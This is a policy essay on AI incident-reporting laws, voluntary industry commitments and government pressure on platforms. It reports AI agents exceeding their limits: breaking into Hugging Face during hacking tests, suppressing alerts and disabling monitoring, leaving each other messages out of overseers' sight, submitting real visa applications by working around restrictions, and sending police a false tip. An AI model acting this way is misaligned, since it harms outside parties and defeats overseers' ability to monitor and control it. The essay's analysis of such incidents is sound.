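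More usefully, Illinois requires large developers to hire an outside auditor each year who has no financial interest in the company, and to give that auditor access to unredacted documents. The auditor reviews the company's internal controls and assesses whether it follows its safety framework. The company then publishes a redacted version of the report. Such an audit might have found that monitors were not running on OpenAI's hacking tests, if the company's framework required them. However, the auditor would not be investigating a particular incident, and the requirement does not begin until 2028.

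New York and Illinois also charge large developers for the cost of administering the law, so the offices that read the reports don't have to compete with other state programs for funding. New York's office can also make rules, and may consider requiring more information after a critical safety incident. It could use this power to ask about causes and repairs, but it probably could not redefine "critical safety incident", because the legislature wrote the definition into the Act.

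Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for identifying dangerous models by the computing power used to train them. They would look instead at how much autonomy an agent has, what tools it can use and where it is working. They also argue that when anyone can download and run a model, its developer may never see what goes wrong, so the duty to report should extend to others in the supply chain. California's law also relies on a computing threshold, and only encourages developers to report incidents involving models below it.

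### Why legislators set the threshold so high

SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down and to hire independent auditors. Penalties for a first offence could have reached 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 per cent for later offences. In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, and might give the public a false sense of security. He wanted rules based on evidence. He also wrote that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, which fits poorly with the law he later signed, whose reporting duty mostly begins after someone has been hurt.

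That feature resulted from bargaining. Anthropic gave Wiener technical help with SB 53, and he talked with TechNet, a technology trade group (San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*). OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with links to the Democratic Party over the previous year, according to a Politico story cited in Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*.

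In early September 2025, a week before the final votes, legislators narrowed SB 53 "to address opposition concerns", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). They dropped independent audits, reduced the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited "certain categories" of critical safety incident to those that cause harm. The committee's list of changes does not name the categories, but in the final law the first and the third, which is loss of control, require death or bodily injury. If loss of control had counted without death or injury, OpenAI would have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

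The bargaining raised some thresholds but lowered the one for catastrophic risk. In July, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a catastrophic risk as one that would cause more than 100 deaths, and the final figure is 50 deaths or serious injuries. This concession to the bill's supporters had no effect on any of the 2026 breaches.

The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and another trade group opposed the bill. They argued that a company might not know all the facts within 15 days, that $1 million was too high a penalty for a paperwork error, and that firms should have at least 60 days to correct a violation before being penalized. They also worried that criminals or foreign governments might steal sensitive reports from Cal OES. The concern about theft is reasonable, since a report could describe a weakness that the company has not yet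 fixed. The objection to the 15-day deadline is weaker, because a company can file a short notice and amend it.

An emergency office could also miss a serious incident if it received every minor security alert from large companies. The figures from 2026 suggest that a middle course is possible. Short notices on the 80 or more losses of control that OpenAI reported to California's attorney general would not overwhelm a small team, although the total would grow once other companies reported and OpenAI finished searching its old records.

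However, a threshold based on serious harm excludes events that might have served as warnings. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May and the monitoring alert in June had hurt nobody, so neither was reportable unless the fourth category was read very broadly. If the message board had been reported in May, someone outside the company could have asked about it. That might not have prevented the July attack, since an official might have understood the board no better than OpenAI's leaders did.

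Bauer-Kahan told the August hearing it was "no secret" that no frontier company's models had met the law's thresholds when it passed. Legislators had in effect written a law for future models. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer to keep up with the technology. The law does not require it to do the same for the definition of a critical safety incident.

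### What officials could do without a reporting duty

Cal OES could not order OpenAI to report on the Hugging Face breach or fine it for not doing so. The state had to rely on what OpenAI chose to publish or show METR, and on an investigation under general law. That investigation took months and ended in a dispute over what the company was withholding. Members of Congress demanded key records "to little avail", according to Mission Local.

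Federal law does not fill the gap. *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* (Merken and Scarcella, 2026) explains that a company that finds alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to disclose it unless there is also a data breach, an effect on investors, harm to consumers or a rule for its industry. It also describes a bill in Congress that would require companies to report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Such a duty would have covered the message board in May.

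### Amendments and the federal threat

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the breach its leaders have publicly called for SB 53 to be stronger. GovAI wants reporting laws to cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. At the end of November, California's definition of a reportable incident was still narrow, as were those due to take effect in New York and Illinois.

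The Trump administration has tried to discourage state AI laws. On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge those that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025)). The Justice Department can sue states, and the government can reduce their broadband funding. But the order itself cannot overturn a state law, which would take a court ruling or an act of Congress, and Hochul and Pritzker both signed their bills anyway. Pritzker said that Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois.

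All three states let their officials designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are at least roughly equivalent to the state's own. Developers may then choose to follow the federal standard instead. In Illinois, the federal standard must also require independent audits, and New York requires copies of the reports.

Guidance documents are usually voluntary, but if a state designated a federal one and a company chose to follow it, any failure to meet its standards would violate state law. The federal government could therefore supply the content of a binding rule without passing one. To qualify, however, the guidance would only have to match the states' current reporting standards, which did not cover the Hugging Face breach.

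## Voluntary commitments to the White House

The United States has no federal reporting law for frontier AI, and presidents from both parties have relied on voluntary commitments from the companies instead. Joe Biden's administration obtained the first set in 2023. Donald Trump's administration obtained another on 29 September 2026, ten weeks after OpenAI admitted the Hugging Face breach. Ten days later, Trump's officials told the companies that disclosing incidents was "not optional".

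### The promises of 2023 and 2024

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments in July 2023. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to test their models for dangers such as the ability to hack, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to protect their models' weights, and to reward outsiders who found flaws. The other four commitments covered marking AI-generated content, publishing what models can and cannot do, research on risks to society, and work on problems such as climate change and cancer.

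The July version applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, so it might not have covered any models from a company that trailed the leaders. The September version applied to any model more powerful than the company's own earlier models. The companies said they intended to keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects took effect. The commitments therefore remained in place after Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

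In May 2024, at an international AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Their main new promise was to publish a safety framework stating the level of severe risk they would not accept, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. OpenAI already had such a document, the Preparedness Framework that California now accuses it of neglecting. California's SB 53 later turned part of this promise into law by requiring large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

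### How the companies scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, checked whether the signatories of the 2023 commitments had kept them. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They searched each company's own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point for each indicator with enough evidence. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

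The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, or 25 of the 30 indicators, and Apple, the last to sign, scored lowest, with 13 per cent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60 per cent. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company got full marks.

The companies scored lowest by far on protecting model weights, averaging 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards, so this was one of the more important promises.

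The 17 per cent score for security may understate how secure the companies were. They had not promised to publish their security arrangements and had good reasons to keep some of them private, and a few signatories hardly develop models. The high scores warrant equal caution, because companies may have had their own reasons for doing what they promised, as may members of the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Wang and colleagues criticise the White House for not setting up a way to monitor the commitments, which left the public unable to tell what difference they had made.

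OpenAI's first place also did not predict the 2026 incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. The indicators gave companies credit for running such tests, but none covered keeping the model contained during them. A company could have kept every 2023 promise and still had the same accident.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence at a meeting with Trump. "Super intelligence" here means advanced AI. On the same day, Trump ordered the federal government to use the phrase in place of "AI". Microsoft and Amazon, which had both signed the 2023 voluntary commitments, did not sign the accord.

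Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page, deliberately light-touch pact that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including internal monitoring, reviews by outside evaluators and independent board-level oversight. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the pact as voluntary and also says it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight.

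Kanchwala (2026) points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* that the Accord creates no binding rules, so a signatory that breaks it faces no legal penalty under it. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". The text refers vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which leaves room for tougher rules. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

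A company that publicly promises independent audits and then does not arrange them could be penalized indirectly, through a suit for deceiving the public. California's case against OpenAI already relies on the company's safety promises, and the Federal Trade Commission can bring similar cases. But a court would need to know what the company had promised, and a single page shared by six companies may not be specific enough.

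Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, fit each company's place in the industry, and let the public verify them. The Accord seems to do poorly on the first two, because it is very short and puts Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, under the same pact as OpenAI. It could be easier to verify than the 2023 commitments because it provides for outside evaluators, but the public will benefit only if those evaluators see the relevant evidence and can publish their findings.

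Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation for safety and security standards, according to *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026). Such a body could resemble Responsible Care, which expelled no members, or the nuclear operators' institute, which could turn to a federal regulator with the power to close a plant. No federal regulator has comparable powers over AI models.

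### Twenty visa applications

Clayton chairs the Super Intelligence Force, the White House task force that implements the Accord. Its first case came from Anthropic, a signatory. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through the department's public website, one in May and 19 in August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of the form. Hoefer explains that when the practice copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it. The applications were incomplete, and the department processed none of them. The department said nobody had hacked or compromised its systems.

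In July another Anthropic model had sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Anthropic noticed in late September and told the police in early October. The police criticised the roughly two-month delay in detecting and reporting it.

Anthropic published its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, late on 9 October. The company called the impact minimal and said that in most cases the model had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. It also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This specific change would have stopped the visa applications even if the model had tried just as persistently to submit the form. But the suspension is temporary and some tests need the live web, so the lasting fix will be the conditions Anthropic sets for restoring access.

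The account confirmed the Philadelphia case but gave no details about the other government agencies involved, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A State Department official provided the figure of 20 visa applications.

### No law behind the word "must"

The task force responded the same day. Its leaders said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models" and act quickly to remedy any harm. They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public, and to offer those organisations help at once. They called all this "a critical national security obligation".

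The officials cited no statute. Their statement, which Curi and colleagues print in full, bases the demand on the government's general responsibility to protect its systems and the public, and on the memorandum of understanding that Trump had secured from the leading companies. The memorandum is non-binding, so it creates no legal duty even for the companies that signed it, yet the task force applied its demand to every AI company. The task force did not say what would happen to a company that kept quiet. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the directive a rare attempt by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI companies.

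Officials also did not use an early chance to create a legal basis. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force adopted its charter but discussed no new laws or rules. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that adopting the charter began a 120-day period, ending around 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risks from the president's science advisers.

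Companies still had some reason to take the demand seriously because of who made it. Andrew Ferguson, who helps lead the task force, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission. Emil Michael, another of its leaders, is an under secretary at the Pentagon, which buys AI. A company that wants federal contracts or hopes to avoid a federal investigation has reason to stay on good terms with both men, although the Constitution restricts some threats by officials.

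The task force's demand did not clearly lead to any fix. Anthropic had already contacted the government by then, and within hours of the demand it announced the suspension of internet access. It had probably decided on that measure beforehand, though officials may have pressed for it in private.

### What the federal practices ask for

The day after the task force's meeting, three agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards; the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency; and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian networks. The document's ten practices are voluntary and run from preparation and detection to response, recovery and reporting. The last three are to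 coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly.

The definitions may matter more than the practices. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and thereby compromises the limits its operator set on the task or the measures that keep humans in charge. An event can qualify even if it affects nobody outside the company. A near miss is an event that did not become a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The agencies do not count an event as a control incident if its primary cause was actions that an attacker directed, for example by planting malicious instructions on a web page.

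The Hugging Face breach, the Medicare intrusion and the visa applications would very probably meet this definition, while none clearly fits the four categories in California's law. The message board that OpenAI's staff noticed in May would probably meet it too, or at least qualify as a near miss. The word "significant" leaves some uncertainty, because the agencies ask each company to set its own criteria for severity and list severity scores as an area for future work. Two companies could therefore classify the same event differently.

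Several of the practices match failures that had already happened in 2026.

| Federal practice | What happened without it |
|---|---|
| Limit communication between agents to intended channels | OpenAI's agents left one another messages in a software-package service |
| Restrict network access, where possible to an approved list | Anthropic's model moved from a practice form to the live State Department site |
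| Assume that agents will find and exploit misconfigurations | Claude models reached real companies' systems through a test that was wrongly connected to the internet |
| Validate monitors and keep them secure | OpenAI's agents suppressed alerts and turned monitoring off |
| Verify and strengthen containment before resuming activity | OpenAI restarted its tests after the repairs of early July, and the agents soon had a new message board |

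Most of this is familiar security work. Thallam (2026), in *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, argues that the recent testing failures came from faulty test environments, not from models outsmarting the people overseeing them, and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. This is largely right for the visa applications, since an approved list containing only the practice site would have been enough. But the paper does not explain why a model looks for the real form when the practice form will not load. Better test environments will not help if the same model later works for a customer who has given it full internet access.

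For the repair itself, the practices call for root-cause analysis, a reconstruction of what the agents did, and an after-action report, as Hoefer notes. The agencies also recommend working with independent auditors and evaluators, but no federal rule requires companies to do any of this.

### The reporting process in November

Michael had the job of designing a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The system would cover more than the three agencies' practices do, since a jailbreak is something a user does to a model. In the meantime, a company could report a control incident through the channels the agencies had set up for sharing information with them.

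The task force met again on Thursday 12 November, and accounts of the meeting differ. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that officials discussed standards for AI developers and how to get banks, energy companies and emergency services to tell the government about attacks carried out with AI. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news page of a software vendor, says instead that the aim was to get AI companies to report incidents. It says officials advised federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for the next 12 months because existing enforcement standards might discourage companies from sharing information.

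Both subjects may have come up, but the account based on Reuters is the safer one on who was expected to report. This matters for incidents like those of 2026, because a bank can report only an attack it has noticed, and Services Australia had not noticed OpenAI's. If the offer of leniency was for banks and power companies, it did nothing to encourage the developer to report, and the developer is sometimes the only party that knows about an attack.

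If the offer extended to AI companies, it was a sharp change from October, when the same officials warned that they would not tolerate delayed notification. It would have protected the companies only from federal agencies. State attorneys general and private plaintiffs could still sue, and California sued OpenAI four days after the meeting.

Emergent adds that Michael was still working with the companies on standard reporting protocols. No finished reporting system is publicly known to have launched in the following weeks. In early December, companies had an official demand for immediate disclosure and a set of voluntary practices, but apparently no settled procedure for what to send Michael's office and when.

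### Why some companies disclosed sooner

Companies published a great deal in the autumn of 2026 without any law clearly requiring it. On 16 September OpenAI described six more incidents when it announced its own framework for reporting misalignment, according to the headline of *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* (Wheatley, 2026). Anthropic published its report three weeks later, in October. Google was slower and spoke publicly about Gemini's break-ins only when a newspaper asked (Fischer and Presta), though it may have told the companies or the government privately before then.

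In several of these cases, someone outside the company already knew about the incident, as Hugging Face did with the July breach and Reuters did with the German wiki. A company loses little by disclosing an incident that others already know about.

Anthropic's October disclosure is better evidence of voluntary candour. The State Department had not processed the applications, and no journalist is known to have asked about them. Anthropic could probably have said nothing for a long time, but it told the department one to three weeks after finding the incidents in late September.

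Several pressures were nonetheless acting on Anthropic. It had signed the Accord on 29 September and had seen OpenAI suffer for its late notice to Australia. On 6 October its witness assured Australian parliamentarians that the company would promptly tell their government about any such case, and two days later it contacted the State Department. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public, which gave it a strong reason not to let investors discover later that its models had been filing forms with the government. Its leaked prospectus warned investors of catastrophic risks from its technology. Nobody outside Anthropic can say which of these pressures mattered most.

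The longer delay in Anthropic's cases came before the company knew about them. The first visa application went in during May, so at least four months passed before the company noticed. A promise to disclose immediately does not shorten that period. Logging and monitoring, which the federal practices include, could shorten it, but a company has to pay for them before it knows whether there is anything to find.

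### The case for voluntary agreements

The Accord came ten weeks after OpenAI's admission, and the federal practices followed less than three weeks later. Australia will not introduce its bill until 2027, and Illinois's audits do not begin until 2028. Technical advice is also easier to revise than a statute, which is useful while agents keep finding new ways out of their test environments.

According to Wang and colleagues, voluntary measures also let companies try different methods, aim at something other than minimising their legal risk, and follow one approach across countries with different laws. But companies can decline to take part, carry out only some of what they promised, or do it in a way that nobody can verify. A public pledge can give the impression of action where nothing has changed. Measures that work only if every company adopts them are especially likely to fail. Containment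 may be one of these, since a developer that slows its tests to isolate them properly can fall behind one that does not.

Speed is also less useful if the resulting commitments are weak. The White House obtained the 2023 commitments quickly, but two years later researchers still had to search company websites to infer whether the signatories had kept them. Some of the 2026 breaches led to outside investigations with useful lessons, but GovAI observes that these investigations were voluntary and limited, and left important questions open. It wants reporting regimes that reliably lead to independent investigation. Thallam likewise suggests that Congress could create an incident-reporting regime.

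The best argument for the voluntary approach may be that it allows broad definitions. Under the federal definitions, a control incident can happen during internal use and harm nobody, and the agencies define near misses separately so that companies can report those too. The three agencies could write such broad definitions partly because no company would pay a fine for an incident that met them. When California's legislators wrote a binding definition, they narrowed it under pressure from opponents until it left out the Hugging Face breach. If Congress tried to make the federal definitions compulsory, it would probably face the same lobbying, and companies that now volunteer minor incidents would have a reason to consult their lawyers before reporting them.

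## Government pressure on social media companies

The White House's demand that AI companies disclose incidents follows an American practice of pressing companies to act without formally ordering them to. Officials have done this for decades with book distributors, insurers and social media companies. Usually the company complies, and the people whose speech was restricted sue. In these cases, courts distinguish persuasion, which the Constitution allows, from coercion, which it forbids when the aim is to suppress speech. European officials pressed social media companies to remove illegal hate speech and then counted how often they did, so there are figures on the results.

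### Where persuasion becomes coercion

In 1956 Rhode Island set up a commission to encourage morality in youth. As Gillman, Graber and Whittington explain in *American Constitutionalism*, it could investigate and publicise but mostly could not regulate. It wrote to a book distributor, listing titles it considered unsuitable for under-18s and asking for the distributor's "cooperation". It also told the distributor that the local police had the lists and that the commission had a duty to recommend prosecutions for obscenity. The distributor stopped circulating the books, and a police officer later visited to check what it had done.

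Four publishers sued, and the state conceded that several of the listed publications were not legally obscene. In *Bantam Books, Inc. v. Sullivan* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that this "system of informal censorship" was unconstitutional. The Court considered it more dangerous to free speech than criminal prosecution, because a prosecutor has to prove at trial that a book is obscene. The commission had given the publishers no notice or hearing, and no judge reviewed its lists. The commission's lack of power to punish anyone did not change the result, because the distributor reasonably took the letters as a threat and so did not comply voluntarily.

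The modern test comes from a case about insurance. In 2018 Maria Vullo, who headed New York's Department of Financial Services, was investigating policies that the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group, offered its members. One policy covered intentional criminal acts, which New York law did not allow. After a gunman murdered 17 people at a school in Parkland, Florida, Vullo met executives of Lloyd's, the London insurance market. According to the NRA, she told them that her department would be less interested in unrelated technical violations if Lloyd's stopped insuring gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed. She later wrote to insurers and banks on official letterhead, encouraging them to consider the reputational risk of dealing with the NRA.

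In *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* (2024), all nine U.S. Supreme Court justices agreed that the NRA had a valid claim if its allegations were true. A plaintiff must show that someone could reasonably understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of adverse government action to punish or suppress speech. An offer to overlook violations can be as coercive as a threat to prosecute them. Lower courts consider the official's words and tone, whether the official has regulatory authority, whether the recipient perceived a threat, and whether the official mentioned adverse consequences, but no single factor is decisive. The justices observed that a strongly worded letter from a federal prosecutor would worry a local group more than one from an out-of-state school board.

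The ruling leaves officials a good deal of room. Vullo was free to criticise the NRA, even forcefully, and to pursue the real violations of insurance law, for which the insurers paid fines of $7 million, $5 million and $1.3 million. She could not use her enforcement power to punish the NRA for its views. According to Wikipedia's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo*, the appeals court dismissed the NRA's suit in 2025 and gave Vullo qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless the law was already clearly established when they acted.

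The plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* were two states and five social media users, according to SCOTUSblog. They said that federal officials had pressed platforms to censor their posts. Much of the dispute concerned posts about COVID-19. A district judge ordered officials across the Biden administration to stop pressing platforms, and an appeals court narrowed the order.

In June 2024 the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) threw out what remained of the injunction in Murthy v. Missouri by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs lacked standing. Standing requires an injury that the defendant caused and that the court can remedy. The users had to connect a particular official's pressure on a particular platform to the suppression of their own posts, and to get an injunction they also had to show that it was likely to happen again. The majority found that the platforms had their own reasons to moderate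 and often used their own judgment. The Court did not decide whether the officials had coerced anyone. The ruling therefore left the test for coercion unchanged but made it harder for users to get a court to apply it.

The same difficulty arises with OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face breach.

### Two settlements in 2026

Murthy went back to the district court, and after Donald Trump took office in 2025 the Justice Department stopped defending the Biden officials' actions. The parties settled in March 2026 through a consent decree, an agreement that a judge approves and can enforce. The decree is narrow, as DiResta (2026) explains in *What the Murthy v. Missouri and Daily Wire Consent Decrees Do—and Don’t—Establish*. It binds the Surgeon General, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and CISA, the cybersecurity agency that later helped write the federal practices for AI incidents.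 They may not threaten Facebook, Instagram, X, LinkedIn or YouTube to get the plaintiffs' protected speech removed, or direct the platforms' decisions about it. They may still tell a platform that a post is false or harmful if they attach no threat. The decree lasts ten years and protects only the individual plaintiffs' accounts and the official accounts of Missouri and Louisiana, according to Particle News' *judge approves 10 year decree curbing federal pressure on social media*.

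The Louisiana Attorney General's Office presents the decree as a victory over "a far-reaching and widespread censorship campaign", quoting judges who had sided with the plaintiffs. DiResta replies that the decree contains no such finding, that the defendant expressly admitted nothing in it, and that by 2026 the defendant wanted to lose. DiResta has a stake in the dispute, having worked at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that the plaintiffs accused of helping the censors. But the text of the decree supports DiResta's reading.

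The other case concerned people who track Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). In October 2025 Apple removed Eyes Up, an app that archives videos of ICE operations, and Facebook disabled a group called "ICE Sightings – Chicagoland". Pam Bondi, then attorney general, said publicly that the government "had Apple and Google take down the ICEBlock apps", referring to a similar app. Kristi Noem, then homeland security secretary, wrote that platforms must be "PROACTIVE" in stopping people from identifying agents, and promised prosecutions. Goldman (2026), in *The Federal Government Used Jawboning to Censor ICE Transparency Initiatives*, quotes the judge's conclusion that these statements were "intimations of a threat", which was enough under Bantam Books. By taking credit for removals, officials also helped establish the causal link that was missing in Murthy, so an official who applied the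 same pressure quietly would be much harder to sue.

On 5 May, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois issued its *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026). It bars the defendants from any action, "formal or informal", to pressure Meta or Apple to suppress the group or the app, or to demand that they do so. The defendants also had to notify both companies of the order within a week, including everyone there whom officials had contacted about the removals. FIRE, the free-speech organisation that brought the case, announced in its statement *VICTORY* that the government had agreed on 12 November to make the injunction permanent.

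The judge could not order Apple or Facebook to restore anything, because neither was a defendant and both may decide what they carry. Apple had told the app's creator that the app broke a rule against "mean-spirited content" and had rejected his appeal, according to The Indianapolis Focal's *Trump administration backs off effort to censor Indiana man's ICE monitoring app* (2026). People could still get the app from Google's store and its own website. AppleInsider's *Safety concerns forced ICEblock removal, Apple tells lawmaker* (2026) reports that Apple told a lawmaker in September that it had removed ICEBlock and similar apps for safety. Apple may believe this, but giving any other reason would also be awkward for the company. Officials got the apps removed quickly. Thirteen months later they had promised to stop the pressure, but its effect could remain.

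### The case against jawboning, and the reply

Derek Bambauer, an American law professor, made the general argument against informal government pressure in *Against Jawboning*, a 2015 article in the Minnesota Law Review. He is mainly concerned with threats that officials make at the edge of their legal authority or beyond it. A legislature passes a statute in public, voters know whom to blame for it, and a court can strike it down. A threat made by phone has none of these safeguards. A user whose post is removed sees only the company's decision and may never learn that an official asked for it.

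Online platforms are also easy to pressure. They carry the speech of millions of people and gain almost nothing from any one post, so a sensible manager will delete a post to avoid a dispute with a regulator. The person who wrote the post cares much more about it but takes no part in the discussion. Bambauer concludes that informal pressure is least legitimate where it gets around the strongest limits on government, such as those that protect speech.

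Defenders of contact between officials and platforms point out that officials often know things companies do not. A health agency may see that a rumour about a medicine is sending people to hospital, or the FBI may discover that a foreign intelligence service runs a set of accounts. If a court treated every message as coercion, cautious officials would stop sending them. Something like this seems to have happened after the first Murthy injunction in July 2023. In November, Meta said that the federal government had paused sharing information about foreign election interference since July. At the Supreme Court argument, Justice Elena Kagan said that she, like Justice Brett Kavanaugh, had experience of encouraging the press to suppress its own speech. Officials routinely make such requests, and newspapers often refuse them.

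This reply is persuasive about warnings and criticism, and Bambauer's argument is persuasive about threats. They conflict mostly over messages in between, such as when an official with power over a company repeatedly asks it in private why a post is still up. Judges can rule on these messages only if someone brings them to court. A public log of government requests would help, since affected users could see what officials had asked for and officials could still send warnings. Some entries would need to be delayed, such as those describing an unfixed security flaw. A log would be harder to adopt in fields that rely on confidentiality, such as bank supervision.

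### Counting removals under the European code

On 31 May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube agreed a code of conduct on illegal hate speech with the European Commission. They promised to review most valid notices within 24 hours and to remove posts where necessary. The code had no penalties. However, the Commission arranged for outside organisations to send the companies notices for several weeks at a time and record what happened, which is more than the White House did with its 2023 commitments. The Commission published these results:

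| Results published | Notices sent | Reviewed within 24 hours | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 600 | 40% | 28% |
| June 2017 | 2,575 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 2,982 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 4,392 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 4,364 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 4,543 | 81% | 62.5% |
| November 2022 | 3,634 | 64% | 64% |

Early on, the companies went from removing about a quarter of the reported posts to removing more than two-thirds in a little over a year. That is a better result than any King and Lenox found in the chemical industry.

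It is less clear that the promise alone caused the change. In 2017 Germany passed a law with fines of up to €50 million for large platforms that failed to deal properly with complaints about illegal posts, and the Commission was saying it might legislate too. Advertisers were also putting pressure on the companies. There was no comparison group of similar platforms that had not signed. The pattern fits Braithwaite's account of persuasion backed by a possible penalty, but staffing increases that the companies had already planned would have produced much the same figures.

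The share of reviews completed within 24 hours fell from 90 per cent in 2020 to 64 per cent in 2022, and this decline is also hard to explain. The organisations collected the last set of data in the spring of 2022, before Elon Musk bought Twitter that October, so his purchase cannot be the reason. More companies had joined the code by then, among them TikTok, so the later averages describe a different group. The pandemic had disrupted moderation teams, and the organisations may have been reporting harder cases. The Commission had no power under the code to do anything about the decline.

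The figures also covered only posts that a selected group of organisations chose to report, most of them charities that work against racism and other discrimination. The removal rate is the share of those notices that led to a removal, so it does not measure the amount of hate speech online. A platform that removed seven of ten reported posts would score 70 per cent even if ten thousand similar posts stayed up unreported. Its score would be the same whether the seven posts were removed before anyone read them or after a million people had.

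A higher removal rate also does not always mean better moderation. The organisations believed the posts they reported were illegal, but no court had ruled on them, and some of the refusals may have been right. In the 2020 results, companies removed 83.5 per cent of the reported posts that called for murder or violence, but only 57.8 per cent of those that used defamatory words or pictures about a group. This suggests that the companies used some judgment, and that the overall rate depended partly on which kinds of post the organisations reported. The monitoring did not count lawful posts that companies removed by mistake, so a platform could have scored 100 per cent by deleting everything anyone complained about.

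Two digital-rights groups, European Digital Rights and Access Now, left the Commission's discussions with the industry when the code came out. They objected that the code had companies judge posts mainly by their own rules and only secondarily by the law, which left decisions about legality to private firms. The legal scholar Danielle Citron later warned of "censorship creep" because companies tend to apply one set of rules worldwide, so a promise to officials in Brussels can lead them to remove a post in a country where it is lawful. Bambauer's complaint about American jawboning applies here too, since a user who lost a post under a company's rules could not easily challenge the Commission's part in it.

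### Legal duties behind the code

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online platforms, has applied to the largest ones since August 2023. Platforms must let people report illegal content. They must also give users reasons for removing their posts and offer a way to appeal, which addresses the wrongful removals that the code's monitoring ignored. The DSA does not set a quota for removals. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their services create, take steps to reduce them, and have an independent auditor check their compliance every year. The Commission can fine them up to 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

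In January 2025 the Commission brought a revised hate-speech code into this system. The signatories, which include Meta, TikTok, X and YouTube, commit to review at least two-thirds of the notices from designated monitoring organisations within 24 hours. Companies reviewed 90 per cent of notices within that time in 2020 and 64 per cent in 2022, so meeting the target would mostly prevent a further decline.

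Signing is still voluntary, but once a large platform has signed, its annual audit must cover the commitments it made. A platform that ignores the code therefore risks a bad audit and closer scrutiny from the Commission over whether it is reducing its risks as the law requires. The platforms choose and pay their auditors, as AI companies presumably will under the Illinois law. The DSA includes rules to protect the auditors' independence, such as a ban on fees that depend on the audit's result.

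TikTok's response to the European Commission in 2024 shows how quickly a company can act when the regulator has real powers. TikTok had launched a version of its app in France and Spain that paid users in vouchers for watching videos. On 22 April the Commission opened proceedings and said it intended to order TikTok to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them voluntarily two days later, and in August it made a binding commitment to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to replace it with a similar one. Anyone with a phone could check that the rewards had gone, and TikTok would be breaking the law if it brought them back.

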